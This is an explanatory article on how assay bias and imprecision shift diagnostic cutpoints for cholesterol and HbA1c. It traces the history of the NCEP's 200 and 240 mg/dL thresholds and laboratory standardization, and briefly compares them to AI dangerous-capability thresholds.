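# Diagnostic cutpoints and assay standardization: cholesterol, HbA1c and the parallel with AI capability thresholds

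## What a cutpoint requires of the laboratory

A diagnostic cutpoint is the value of a test result at which a medical decision changes. HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood glucose over the past two to three months. An adult meets a criterion for diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% but not at 6.4%. For total cholesterol, the usual American cutpoints are 200 milligrams per decilitre of serum (mg/dL), where "desirable" becomes "borderline high", and 240 mg/dL, where "borderline high" becomes "high". Laboratories measure both substances with many competing assays. An assay is a method of measurement together with its instrument, reagents and calibration. Two assays can give different numbers for the same blood, so the same published cutpoint can classify a patient differently at different laboratories.

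Companies that build advanced AI models now use similar cutpoints. They set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability to cause serious harm at which a model needs extra safeguards. Developers, government institutes and outside organizations all produce scores relevant to these thresholds. Scores from different testers may not belong on one scale, a problem that laboratory medicine has worked on for decades with cholesterol and HbA1c.

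### A line on a continuous scale

Neither cholesterol nor HbA1c has a level that separates the healthy from the sick. *Serum Cholesterol Levels and Risk of Cardiovascular Death*, a meta-analysis of cohort studies, found a log-linear relation between total cholesterol and death from cardiovascular disease, meaning that each equal increase in cholesterol multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. A relation of that shape has no natural threshold at 240 mg/dL. People in the highest cholesterol categories died of cardiovascular disease at about 1.27 times the rate of those in the lowest, although the size of the effect varied moderately between studies.

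Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, describe disease as continuous with health, with experts setting a cutpoint where the evidence shows a significant risk. Their main example is blood glucose. In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered its cutpoint for fasting glucose from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L, so people between those two figures then met the definition of diabetes with no change in their blood. The Association and the World Health Organization still disagree about the upper limit of normal fasting glucose, which the Association sets at 5.6 mmol/L and the WHO at 6.1.

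A cutpoint is a decision, and a panel can defend it only by pointing to what happened to people with results above and below it. The "normal range" on a laboratory report, by contrast, usually just covers the results of 95% of a group of presumably healthy people and does not indicate risk.

### Bias, imprecision and total error

*Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), illustrates the two ways an assay can go wrong. Suppose a sample whose true cholesterol is 200 mg/dL is tested ten times on one analyser. If the analyser reads 220 every time, it is perfectly precise but has a bias of 10%. Another analyser, whose readings are scattered between 185 and 215 but average 200, has no bias but is imprecise.

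Bias is the consistent difference between what a method reports and the reference value. IUPAC's *systematic error*, an entry in the chemists' standard glossary, defines the underlying quantity as the mean of an infinite number of repeated measurements minus the true value. Even infinite repeats would leave this error in place, so a second blood test will not remove it. Imprecision is the random scatter of repeated results. Laboratories express it as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, so a standard deviation of 6 mg/dL at a mean of 200 mg/dL is a CV of 3%.

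Total error combines bias and CV into one figure, calculated here as the size of the bias plus twice the CV. The National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP), the US government programme behind the country's cholesterol guidelines, set limits of 3% for bias and 3% for the CV. Its 8.9% limit for total error follows from those (3 + 1.96 × 3 = 8.9). The multiplier 1.96, rounded to two in the definition above, covers 95% of a normal distribution. A 200 mg/dL sample should therefore read between about 182 and 218 on at least 95 tests in 100.

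The single figure is convenient, and for anyone interested in cutpoints it hides the important part. An assay with no bias and a CV of 4.4% has a total error of 8.8%. So does an assay with a bias of 8.8% and no scatter at all. A repeat test helps the patient of the first laboratory and does nothing for the patient of the second. Real devices make this trade too. *Simultaneous point-of-care testing of blood lipid profile and glucose*, an evaluation of a portable analyser, reports a cholesterol CV of 3.6%, over the NCEP limit, and a total error of 6.6%, comfortably inside it, because the bias was only −0.4%. (The 6.6% comes from adding the bias with its minus sign. With the bias taken as a size, the total error is about 7.5%, which still passes.)

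### The shifted cutpoint

A cutpoint depends on how the assays in the studies behind it were calibrated. According to the *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the NCEP cutpoints came from national population studies whose assays CDC had standardized to its own reference method. A reference method is the accepted standard for judging routine methods. For cholesterol it is the Abell-Kendall method, which is slow, manual and too expensive for everyday work. A cutpoint of 240 mg/dL therefore means 240 mg/dL as the Abell-Kendall method would measure it. The cutpoint also depends on the type of sample, and CDC uses serum from a vein as its reference material because the original studies did.

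If a clinic's assay reads too high by an amount *b*, a person with a true value *x* gets the result *x* + *b*. That result reaches the cutpoint *c* when *x* reaches *c* − *b*, so the clinic unknowingly applies a cutpoint of *c* − *b* to true values. With an HbA1c assay that reads 0.3 percentage points high, the 6.5% criterion acts as a 6.2% criterion. The GAO's analyser, which reads 10% high, lowers the 240 cutpoint to about 218. An assay that reads low raises the effective cutpoint, so some people who should reach it don't.

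No guideline panel chose 6.2% or 218, and no outcome study supports the clinic's choice of them. In *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, a review for veterinarians, Flatland, Baral and Freeman write that guidelines with fixed decision thresholds in effect assume equal precision and accuracy at every testing site. They think this assumption is probably false, and that instruments can differ enough to change how results near a limit are interpreted.

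A cutpoint needs an assay that agrees with the one used to set it, which is not necessarily the most accurate assay available. For cholesterol, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has a definitive method, based on mass spectrometry, that is more rigorous than the Abell-Kendall method. The GAO reports that when chemists ran both on the same samples, the Abell-Kendall results were about 1.5% higher. A laboratory that matched the definitive method perfectly would measure cholesterol more accurately, but its reading of 240 would correspond to nearly 244 on the scale of the original studies.

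A shifted cutpoint can be repaired by adjusting the assay or by changing the cutpoint. Cardiology has changed the cutpoint for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. For more than 20 years, as Gounden and Moodley recount, each troponin assay has had its own threshold for a heart attack, set at the 99th percentile of healthy people. Every threshold therefore depends on which healthy people the manufacturer tested and how precise the assay was, and there is no standard way to calculate it. For cholesterol, a survey of about a thousand US laboratories in the early 1990s grouped their equipment into 37 combinations of instrument and reagent. With separate cutpoints for each combination, doctors would have had to keep track of 37 pairs of numbers.

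### Traceability and outside checks

Standardization adjusts different assays so that they agree, by making them all traceable to one reference method. JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement defines *metrological traceability* as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from a result back to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

For cholesterol, the chain runs from the definitive method to CDC's Abell-Kendall method, then through a network of reference laboratories to manufacturers and clinical laboratories, and finally to the patient's result. To be certified, a clinical laboratory collects fresh blood from at least six patients, two with cholesterol between 100 and 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240. It analyses each specimen in duplicate on three separate days, freezes a portion, and ships that portion with its results to a reference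 laboratory, which runs the Abell-Kendall method only after receiving those results. To pass, the clinical laboratory must have a CV and a bias of at most 3% each, and CDC specifies that the bias limit applies at exactly 200 and 240 mg/dL. The certificate lasts six months and covers one instrument with one lot of reagent.

Each link in the chain adds uncertainty. The reference laboratories are allowed a bias of up to 1% against CDC and a CV of up to 1%, and between 1995 and 2000 half of their results were within 0.3% of CDC's value. CDC therefore allows the laboratories being tested an extra 0.3%, which raises their working bias limit from 3% to 3.3%.

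CDC also requires close correlation with the reference method, but correlation alone does not show that an assay is accurate, because one that reads every sample 0.3 points high still correlates perfectly with the true values. *Point-of-care HbA1c testing in a tertiary, university referral center* describes a desktop device that correlated strongly with the hospital's laboratory method but failed the limits for agreement the investigators had set in advance. Relying on the device would have changed the treatment decision for 12 of 195 patients, and 8 of those 12 would have missed a step up in treatment they needed.

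A certificate shows how a laboratory performed at one moment. External quality assessment, also called proficiency testing, checks performance over time. An organizer sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results with a target value and with each other. A laboratory that reports 212 for a sample with a target of 200 learns that it reads 6% high, at least on that sample.

Survey organizers usually send laboratories processed material, often freeze-dried, and some instruments respond to it differently than to fresh blood, which chemists call a matrix effect. The GAO summarizes a study of 112 laboratories at US Veterans Affairs hospitals in which six of eight groups of instruments showed a significant matrix effect on the survey material. The worst averaged −8.9%, although results on fresh serum stayed accurate. A survey can therefore show a bias that is absent from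 patients' results. It can presumably also miss a real bias if the matrix effect happens to offset a calibration error.

### How many people a bias moves

A bias changes the label only of people near the line. With an assay that reads 0.3 points high, a person whose true HbA1c is 5.2% gets a result of 5.5%, and nothing follows from it. The people who get the wrong label are those with true values between *c* − *b* and *c*. If *f*(*x*) is the density of people at the true value *x*, their share of the population is

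$$\int_{c-b}^{c} f(x)\,dx \approx f(c)\cdot b$$

as long as *b* is small enough that the density hardly changes over the interval. In words: the share moved is about the density of people at the cutpoint times the bias. Suppose that 2% of the people screened fall into each tenth of a point just below 6.5%. A bias of 0.1 then moves 2% of everyone screened into the diabetic range, and a bias of 0.2 moves 4%. If 6% truly belong there, the smaller bias alone has raised the number of diagnoses by a third.

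The same bias can therefore be trivial at one cutpoint and serious at another. The GAO remarks that at a total cholesterol of 350 mg/dL there is little doubt about the patient's category, and an error of a few per cent does not change it. The average American adult in 1994 had a cholesterol of about 205, so the 200 cutpoint fell near the middle of the population, where the same error could put many people in the wrong category.

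Chai, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes*, provide data for checking the rule. They took HbA1c results from 3,326 adults in Singapore with no known diabetes, treated each result as that person's true value, and simulated 10,000 retests per person, with random error from the assay (a CV of 2%) and from the person's own day-to-day variation (1.8%). Among people with true values of 6.0 to 6.4%, an unbiased assay put 6.3% of retests in the diabetic range (HbA1c of 6.5% or more). An assay with a bias of +2.5%, the upper end of the differences between laboratories that they considered, put 19.6% there. With a bias of −3%, 25% of retests from people whose true values were in the diabetic range fell below it, compared with 10% without bias.

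Their tables imply that about 6% of the sample had true values of 6.5% or above and about 17% had values of 6.0 to 6.4%. On those figures, the positive bias of 0.16 points at the cutpoint raised the share of the whole sample in the diabetic range from about 6.5% to a little over 9%. That implies a density of roughly 1.7% of people per tenth of a point.

Estimating the density at 6.5% from this sample's mean and standard deviation gives the wrong answer. The mean was 5.8% and the standard deviation 0.7, and a bell curve with those values gives a density at 6.5% of about 3.5% of people per tenth of a point, double the figure from the simulation. Presumably a few people with very high values inflate the standard deviation. Using the density rule therefore requires counting the people near the cutpoint.

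### What a repeat test can and cannot do

Clinicians usually guard against a wrong diagnosis by testing again. US guidelines require two abnormal results to diagnose diabetes in someone without unmistakable symptoms. This rule protects very well against random error but poorly against bias.

In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, a person's true HbA1c is 6.2%, and the assay's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and independent from one test to the next. The diagnosis requires two results of 6.5% or more. Without bias, 6.5% is two standard deviations above the true value, so the probability that a single result reaches it is 0.023, and the probability that two in a row do is 0.023 squared, or about 1 in 1,900. If the assay has a bias of +0.3 points, its results centre on 6.5%, so the probability is one in two for a single result and one in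 four for two in a row.

| True HbA1c 6.2%, cutpoint 6.5% | No bias | Bias of +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One result at or above the cutpoint | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2 |
| Two results out of two | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4 |
| Two out of two, with the person's own variation (CV 1.8%) added | 1 in 340 | 1 in 4 |

The second test cuts wrong diagnoses by a factor of 44 in the unbiased laboratory but only by a factor of 2 in the biased one. Averaging repeated tests doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the random error with the square root of the number of tests but leaves the bias unchanged. For a person at 6.3%, the biased assay gives a single result over the cutpoint 75% of the time, and averaging four results raises that to 91%.

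Repeat testing still helps when the error is random. When Chai and colleagues averaged three simulated tests from an unbiased but less precise assay (a CV of 3.5%), the share of people at 6.0 to 6.4% whom it classed as diabetic fell from 11.2% to 5.5%. A second test can also protect against bias, provided it does not share that bias. A second HbA1c from the same analyser would share any calibration error, but the US guidelines let a clinician confirm a high HbA1c with a blood glucose measurement, which that error cannot affect.

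### Laboratories, days and patients

Two cholesterol results from one person can differ because two laboratories calibrate differently, because repeat measurements within one laboratory vary, or because the person's cholesterol changed between tests. The GAO reports that the coefficient of variation (CV) between laboratories measuring the same material was 6.2% in the 1986 survey by the College of American Pathologists, which runs a large proficiency-testing scheme. It puts the CV within a single laboratory at 3.5% in 1985, and the average day-to-day variation in one person's cholesterol at 6.1%.

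That last figure is an average over people who differ widely. In one small study that measured 20 people weekly for four weeks, 8 moved into or out of a risk category, and 2 swung between "desirable" and "high".

Standardization addresses only the differences between laboratories. The survey's 6.2% also includes each laboratory's own scatter, and subtracting that (as variances, 6.2² − 3.5²) leaves about 5% for differences in calibration, or somewhat less, since matrix effects inflate the survey figure. With all three sources of variation combined, a single cholesterol result had a CV of about 8.7% around the person's true average. Perfect standardization would have reduced that to 7.0%, which seems a small improvement for decades of work.

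Removing calibration differences helps more when a patient is tested repeatedly. Averaging four tests taken in different weeks at one laboratory halves the scatter from the laboratory and the patient. The error is then about 6.2% with the calibration differences and 3.5% without them.

With HbA1c, by contrast, the laboratory can easily contribute most of the disagreement between results, because a person's own value varies by only about 1.8%, or roughly 0.12 points near the cutpoint. The bias of 0.3 points in the illustration is more than twice that variation.

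## Cholesterol at 200 and 240 mg/dL: cutpoints set while laboratories still disagreed

In October 1987 an expert panel of the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) announced that the same cholesterol cutpoints, 200 and 240 mg/dL, would apply to all Americans aged 20 or over. Until then doctors had taken age into account when judging a patient's risk, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cholesterol Treatment Guide Issued*.

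The full guidelines, the *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988), appeared in January. In the same month another NCEP panel, the Laboratory Standardization Panel, published *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories* (1988). The panel warned in its introduction, which the GAO quotes, that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists". The programme was asking doctors to classify patients using cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL while acknowledging that many laboratories could not measure cholesterol reliably.

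### The trial and the conference

The NCEP grew out of the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which followed 3,806 middle-aged men with no symptoms of heart disease, whose cholesterol averaged 280 mg/dL. Some took the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine and the others took a placebo. After 7.4 years, 7% of the men on the drug had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, compared with 8.6% of those on the placebo, a 19% reduction in relative risk.

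In late 1984, experts at a National Institutes of Health consensus conference concluded that higher cholesterol meant a higher risk of coronary heart disease and that lowering cholesterol reduced the risk. They called for a national programme to teach doctors and the public about cholesterol. Their statement, *Lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease* (1985), came out the following April, and the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) began the same year.

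The trial gave doctors a reason to treat high cholesterol, but it did not establish where "high" began. Froom and Froom (1990), in *Consequences of the National Cholesterol Education Program*, a critical editorial, point out that every man in the trial still had a cholesterol of at least 265 mg/dL after changing his diet. The trial therefore did not test treatment in patients just above the cutpoints, such as those at 205 or 245. The participants were also all men aged 35 to 59, while the new cutpoints applied to women and to adults of any age. Deaths from all causes hardly differed (3.6% on the drug and 3.7% on the placebo).

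### Where 200 and 240 came from

The cutpoints rest instead on population studies. The GAO cites as an example the screening of about 361,000 men for another trial, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Men at or above the 90th percentile of cholesterol (about 263 mg/dL) were four times as likely to die from coronary heart disease as men in the bottom fifth (below 182 mg/dL). Voss's *Detection, evaluation, and treatment of hypercholesterolemia in adults*, a physician's summary from a symposium that the drug company Merck helped fund, reprints a table of these deaths from the panel's report. The multiples in the version below compare each group with the one before it.

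| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | Coronary deaths per 1,000 men in six years: non-smokers with normal blood pressure | Multiple of the group before | Smokers with high blood pressure | Multiple of the group before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 182 | 1.6 | – | 6.3 | – |
| 182 to 202 | 2.5 | 1.6 times | 10.0 | 1.6 times |
| 203 to 220 | 2.7 | 1.1 times | 15.5 | 1.6 times |
| 221 to 244 | 3.8 | 1.4 times | 16.6 | 1.1 times |
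| 245 or more | 6.4 | 1.7 times | 21.4 | 1.3 times |

Nothing in the table marks 240 as a natural cutpoint. Voss writes that risk rises steeply above 240, and the number of deaths does, but deaths would also climb faster at the top of a smooth log-linear curve. Among the non-smokers, deaths increase by a factor of about 1.6 between the first group and the second, and by about 1.7 between the fourth and the fifth. Among the smokers, the increase between the first two groups is larger than the increase between the last two. Voss himself calls the cutpoints "somewhat arbitrary, but nonetheless necessary".

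The table also shows why the panel did not rely on cholesterol alone. Smokers with high blood pressure and the lowest cholesterol died of coronary disease about as often as healthy non-smokers with the highest cholesterol.

Practical considerations may have influenced the choice of 240 as well. About a quarter of adults had a cholesterol of 240 or more, which by the panel's estimate meant that at least 40 million people needed further evaluation or possible treatment. A cutpoint of 220 would have added many millions more.

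According to CDC, the population studies already shared its Abell-Kendall scale, so the research laboratories had agreed on a scale before any doctor used the numbers. Investigators needed that agreement to compare a cholesterol of 240 mg/dL in one study with 240 in another. The laboratories that served ordinary patients were not held to the same scale.

### What each category led a doctor to do

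Under the 1987 guidelines, a patient with cholesterol below 200 mg/dL received general advice about diet and had another test within five years. A patient at 200 or above had a second test within eight weeks. If the two results were within 30 mg/dL of each other, the doctor averaged them. Otherwise, the doctor ordered a third test and averaged all three.

Patients whose average was 240 or more went on to a fasting test for LDL cholesterol, the fraction most directly related to heart disease. Borderline patients, with averages between 200 and 239, had the LDL test only if they had existing heart disease or at least two other risk factors, such as smoking, high blood pressure or diabetes. The rest of the borderline group received dietary information and an annual retest. Being male counted as a risk factor, so a man who smoked qualified for the LDL test at 200, while a woman who smoked and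 had no other risk factor qualified at 240.

Treatment depended on the LDL result. The panel recommended a full clinical evaluation and a diet for patients with an LDL of 160 mg/dL or more, and for those with an LDL of 130 to 159 who also had heart disease or two risk factors. The first diet limited fat to 30% of calories and cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day. If it failed, patients moved to a stricter one. The panel wanted six months of intensive dieting before a doctor considered drugs, because a patient who started on drugs might take them for life.

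A total cholesterol of 240 thus led first to more blood tests, and to a prescription only several steps later. Even so, Froom and Froom estimated that testing and classifying all Americans aged 20 to 74 would cost about $13 billion before any treatment began. By their figures, 43% of those adults were below 200, 30% were between 200 and 239, and 27% were at 240 or above, so more than half would need at least one further test.

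### How far laboratories disagreed

Critics often cited an exercise from the Laboratory Standardization Panel's 1988 report, in which 5,000 laboratories received a specimen with a true cholesterol of 262.6 mg/dL. According to Froom and Froom, the results ranged from 187 to 379 mg/dL, so at least one laboratory would have classified the donor's cholesterol as desirable.

The range exaggerates the problem, because among 5,000 laboratories a few will make gross mistakes. If results were normally distributed with the 1986 survey's CV of 6.2%, nearly all laboratories would have reported between about 230 and 295 for this sample, and a result of 187 would practically never occur. But about one laboratory in twelve would still have made the smaller error of reporting a value below the 240 cutpoint.

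The GAO gives figures for the coefficient of variation (CV) between laboratories going back to 1949. To show what these figures mean clinically, the last column of the table below estimates how many laboratories would have correctly classified a sample as borderline if its true value were 220 mg/dL, the middle of the borderline band. The estimate assumes that results are normally distributed around the true value.

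| Year | CV between laboratories | Laboratories that would report a true 220 as 200 to 239 |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% | 30% |
| 1969 | 18.5% | 38% |
| 1980 | 11.1% | 59% |
| 1983 | 6.4% | 84% |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 86% |
| 1990 | 5.5 to 7.2% | 79 to 90% |

In 1949 the three categories would have been close to useless, because one standard deviation was 52 mg/dL, wider than the whole borderline band between 200 and 240 mg/dL. By 1983 five laboratories in six would have placed the sample correctly. There was no improvement after that, and the 1990 range is consistent with a slight decline.

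Most of this improvement came from laboratories' calibrations moving closer together. The CV within a single laboratory fell only from 4.1% in 1975 to 3.5% in 1985, while the disagreement that remains after subtracting the within-laboratory share fell from roughly 10% in 1980 to roughly 5% in 1986. It is unclear from the GAO's figures why the calibrations converged. A committee of professional, industrial and government organizations had started work on a national reference system for cholesterol in 1977, which fits the timing. But calibrations also converge when laboratories buy the same few analysers, even if nobody checks those analysers against a reference method.

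The series is also limited to laboratories that took part in the College of American Pathologists proficiency survey, and smaller laboratories generally did not.

### The accuracy goals

The Laboratory Standardization Panel set its first goal in 1988: a single cholesterol result should fall within 14.2% of the true value. In its second report, in 1990, it tightened the limit to 8.9%, to take effect in 1992, with bias and CV each at most 3%. Froom and Froom describe the 1988 standard as a limit of 5% for each, and say that only about half of laboratories met it. (Two limits of 5% would combine to 14.8% under the formula that gives 8.9%, so the GAO's figure of 14.2% presumably comes from slightly different arithmetic.)

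A laboratory working at the first limit could report a true 220 as anything from 189 to 251, so the same patient might come out as desirable, borderline or high. The tighter goal of 8.9% narrows the range to 200 to 240, almost exactly the borderline band. A patient in the middle of the band would then nearly always receive the right category, although patients near its edges would not.

If every laboratory had met the 1992 goal's 3% limits on both bias and CV, the CV between laboratories could not have exceeded about 4.2%. Biases within ±3% have a standard deviation of at most 3%, and combining that with a 3% CV within each laboratory gives √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%. The 1990 survey figures were well above this maximum, but the survey used processed material, which exaggerates disagreement on some instruments. A study by the College of American Pathologists and CDC avoided most of that problem by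 sending out fresh-frozen serum. Across about 900 results, the CV was 4.6%, slightly above the maximum, and the average bias was 0.1%.

In that average, systems that read high cancelled out systems that read low, but a patient whose blood goes to only one system gets that system's full bias. In the same study, 13 of 37 combinations of instrument and reagent had a calibration bias of more than the 3% limit in either direction. Those 13 accounted for roughly three in ten of the laboratories in the GAO's table. Biases across all 37 ranged from −5.6% to +6.3%, so a patient with a true cholesterol of 240 mg/dL would get about 227 on the lowest-reading system and 255 on the highest.

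Even so, when the investigators corrected for the effects of processed material, 92 to 93% of results fell within the 8.9% limit for total error. Many laboratories with biased systems met this limit because they were very precise. They still missed the goal for bias, which matters here because bias effectively moves the cutpoint.

### Certificates for volunteers

CDC set up its network of reference laboratories in 1989. By the time of the GAO's report, the network had nine members in the United States and four abroad. In 1991, 170 laboratories applied for a certificate of traceability and 58% passed. In 1992, 167 applied and 79% passed.

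The improvement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about American laboratories in general. Participation was voluntary, and about one laboratory applied for every 900 medical laboratories registered with the government, not all of which measured cholesterol. Laboratories that volunteer for a test are probably more careful than average. But CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Certification Program* explains that the scheme was meant particularly for laboratories whose equipment lacked a manufacturer's certificate or combined parts from different companies, and such equipment may well perform worse than average. Laboratories that failed could also reapply, so some that passed in 1992 may have failed the year before.

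Thirteen reference laboratories could not have compared samples with every clinical laboratory in the country. According to CDC, the Standardization Panel agreed that the most effective way to standardize measurements was to work through the manufacturers of instruments and reagents. CDC estimated that 95% of the most common types of instrument system had a certificate by 1994. A badly maintained analyser of a certified type can still give wrong results, and CDC officials cautioned that certification established only what a system could do.

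CDC's 1994 notice *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol* cites a national health objective that at least 90% of clinical laboratories meet the accuracy standard for total cholesterol by 2000. This was still a target six years after the guidelines appeared. The GAO found no national data on how many laboratories tested cholesterol, how many devices they used or how many tests they ran, so no one could measure how close laboratories were to meeting it.

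### Doctors' offices, shopping malls and the department's reply

Nearly all the reassuring evidence came from hospital and research laboratories. By October 1993, 154,403 laboratories had registered with the Health Care Financing Administration, the federal agency that regulated them. Of these, 59% were in doctors' offices and 6% were in hospitals. Officials thought as many as 50,000 more should have registered but had not.

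Officials at the agency and at the NCEP worried that doctors' offices had less expertise and depended on small desk-top analysers. In one study of five such devices under tightly controlled conditions, two had a bias below 2% and three had a bias of 5 to 10%. Two of the five had a CV above 10%, more than three times the NCEP's limit.

Cholesterol testing had also spread to health fairs, workplaces and shopping malls, where operators often took blood from a finger. One large study found that blood from a finger gave readings about 7% higher than blood from a vein on the same analyser. At that rate, someone with a venous cholesterol of about 225 mg/dL would reach 240 on a finger sample. The GAO listed other hazards at these sites, including poorly trained staff and badly calibrated machines, but had no data on how often they caused errors.

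A 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, extended federal regulation to almost every laboratory that tested patients. Its proficiency testing required cholesterol results to be within 10% of the target. Inspectors began their visits only in September 1992. In the first 6,200 visits, they found major deficiencies at 500 laboratories, but the agency did not specify what these were or whether any involved cholesterol.

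The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversaw both CDC and the NCEP, replied that measurement had improved substantially and that accuracy across the country was better than the GAO's draft report suggested. It agreed that laboratories needed better materials for checking accuracy. But it opposed the draft's recommendation to study how often measurement error put patients in the wrong category, arguing that such information already existed and that another study would not fix the known problems. The GAO dropped the recommendation, citing work already under way at the National Institutes of Health and CDC.

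The department had a good case for hospital laboratories, where the average bias was close to zero and most results met the goal for total error. Its case was much weaker for doctors' offices and screening sites, because the GAO could find no overall evaluation of their performance. The study the department argued against might have supplied some of that evidence.

### Did the cutpoints have to wait for standardization?

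In CDC's account of its certification programme, the cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL came first and created the need for recommendations on accuracy. CDC says that proper classification at these cutpoints requires standardized measurements, and that the NCEP "therefore" went on to develop the recommendations.

Most of the recorded convergence between laboratories had happened by 1983, before the consensus conference and well before the guidelines. Doctors then used the cutpoints widely before laboratories had finished converging. In 1991, when 42% of the laboratories applying for a certificate failed, CDC surveyed adults in 47 states and the District of Columbia. In the median state, 64% had had their cholesterol checked within the past five years, and 17% had been told by a health professional that it was high.

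Publishing the cutpoints probably added to the pressure for accuracy. A laboratory that reads 5% high attracts little attention if doctors treat cholesterol as a rough indication, but much more if they act differently at 239 and 240. The reference network, the certificates and the tighter goals all followed within three years of the announcement, and certification tests for bias at exactly 200 and 240. The press added to the pressure too. According to the GAO, critical articles in 1987 had drawn attention to unreliable testing. In the proficiency survey, however, results still varied between laboratories about as much in 1990 as they had in 1983.

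Part of the claim is right. The cutpoints could not have come from pooled population studies without a common scale among the research laboratories, and they would have sorted patients badly if laboratories had still disagreed as much as they did in 1949 or 1969. Later standardization was also valuable. *A cost-benefit analysis of lipid standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) credits CDC's programmes with contributing to the fall in heart disease deaths since 1980. But that contribution does not show that laboratories had to be standardized before doctors could use the cutpoints.

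Accurate laboratories alone would not have satisfied the critics. Froom and Froom argued that screening the whole population made sense only if the measurement was reliable and the treatment was safe and reduced both illness and death. Standardization could make the measurement reliable, but it could not make up for a trial that had enrolled only middle-aged men with very high cholesterol.

The cutpoints were tolerable with imperfect laboratories partly because a high result led first to more tests. Averaging repeated tests reduced the effect of random scatter and of day-to-day changes in the patient. The LDL test offered less protection than it seems to, because laboratories usually calculated LDL from the total:

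$$\text{LDL} = \text{total cholesterol} - \text{HDL} - \frac{\text{triglycerides}}{5}$$

HDL is another cholesterol fraction, and triglycerides are a separate type of blood fat. A patient with a total cholesterol of 240, an HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, all in mg/dL, has a calculated LDL of 240 − 50 − 150/5 = 160, exactly at the cutpoint for high risk. If the assay for total cholesterol reads 3% high, the total becomes 247 and the LDL 167. Both rise by the same 7 mg/dL, but the LDL is smaller, so a 3% bias in the total becomes a 4.5% bias in the LDL. An error in HDL shifts the LDL by the same amount in the opposite direction, and federal proficiency testing allowed HDL results to be off by 30%. A laboratory that reported this patient's HDL as 35 instead of 50 would calculate an LDL of 175.

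Doctors had based treatment decisions on an LDL cutpoint of 160 since the first guidelines, but at the end of 1994 the NCEP had still not published an accuracy goal for LDL.

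## How many people a biased cholesterol assay misclassifies

The NCEP's accuracy goals limit the error in a cholesterol result, but an error matters to a patient only if it changes the patient's category. In 2012 the College of American Pathologists published a table showing how many people a given error would misclassify. It uses the cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL and the cholesterol levels of the American population in 1979, from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The fourth column below was added to the College's table and assumes that random errors follow a normal distribution.

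| Bias | CV | Total error | Average size of an error | People put in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 9% | 9.0% | 34% |
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 3.5% | 13% |
| 6% | 0% | 6% | 6.0% | 22% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 2.3% | 9% |
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 4% |

The assays in the first two rows have the same total error, 9%, about the most the NCEP allows, but one misclassifies a third of the population and the other about an eighth.

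### One row by hand

The row for a 3% bias with no scatter needs only a table of the normal distribution. Suppose that cholesterol is normally distributed with a mean of 205 mg/dL, the GAO's figure for American adults in 1994, and a standard deviation of 42, which is an assumption. If the assay reads 3% high, a result reaches 200 when the true value is 200/1.03 = 194.2, and it reaches 240 when the true value is 233.0. The people with the wrong label are those between 194.2 and 200 and those between 233.0 and 240:

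$$\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{200-205}{42}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{194.2-205}{42}\right)\right]+\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{240-205}{42}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{233.0-205}{42}\right)\right]\approx 0.054+0.050$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. About 5% of people cross each cutpoint, or 10.4% in all, close to the College's 11%. The match is worse for large biases. A 9% bias gives about 30%, against 34% in the table, so the normal distribution only roughly describes the 1979 population.

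The College attributes the high numbers to having two cutpoints and to both lying near the middle of the population's cholesterol distribution. To show how much position matters, the table below adds a hypothetical cutpoint at 300 mg/dL to the hand calculation.

| Cutpoint (mg/dL) | People truly at or above it | People a +3% bias adds | Growth of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.7% | 5.4% | 10% |
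| 240 | 20.2% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 0.8% | about 70% |

Moving the cutpoint from the middle of the population out to 300, in the upper tail, would cut the number of wrong labels by a factor of six or more. But a much larger share of the diagnoses would be wrong, because so few people truly have cholesterol that high. Real cholesterol values probably have a longer upper tail than the bell curve, which would make that share smaller.

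### Why the same total error does unequal harm

In every row of the College's table, the share of people in the wrong category is about 3.7 times the average error, so an average error of 1% misclassifies roughly 3.7% of people. Whether the error comes from bias or scatter makes little difference. This is the density rule applied to each cutpoint, with the results added together.

Total error is a poor guide to that average because it includes twice the CV, while the average size of a random error is about 0.8 times the CV. An assay with no bias and a CV of 4.5% has a total error of 9%, but it is typically wrong by 3.6% and would misclassify about 13% of people by the 3.7 rule. An assay with a 9% bias and no scatter has the same total error, but it is wrong by 9% every time.

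So part of the contrast in the table comes from the definition of total error. On a single test, bias misclassifies only slightly more people than the same percentage of imprecision. A 3% bias misclassifies 11% of people, and a 3% CV alone would misclassify about 9%.

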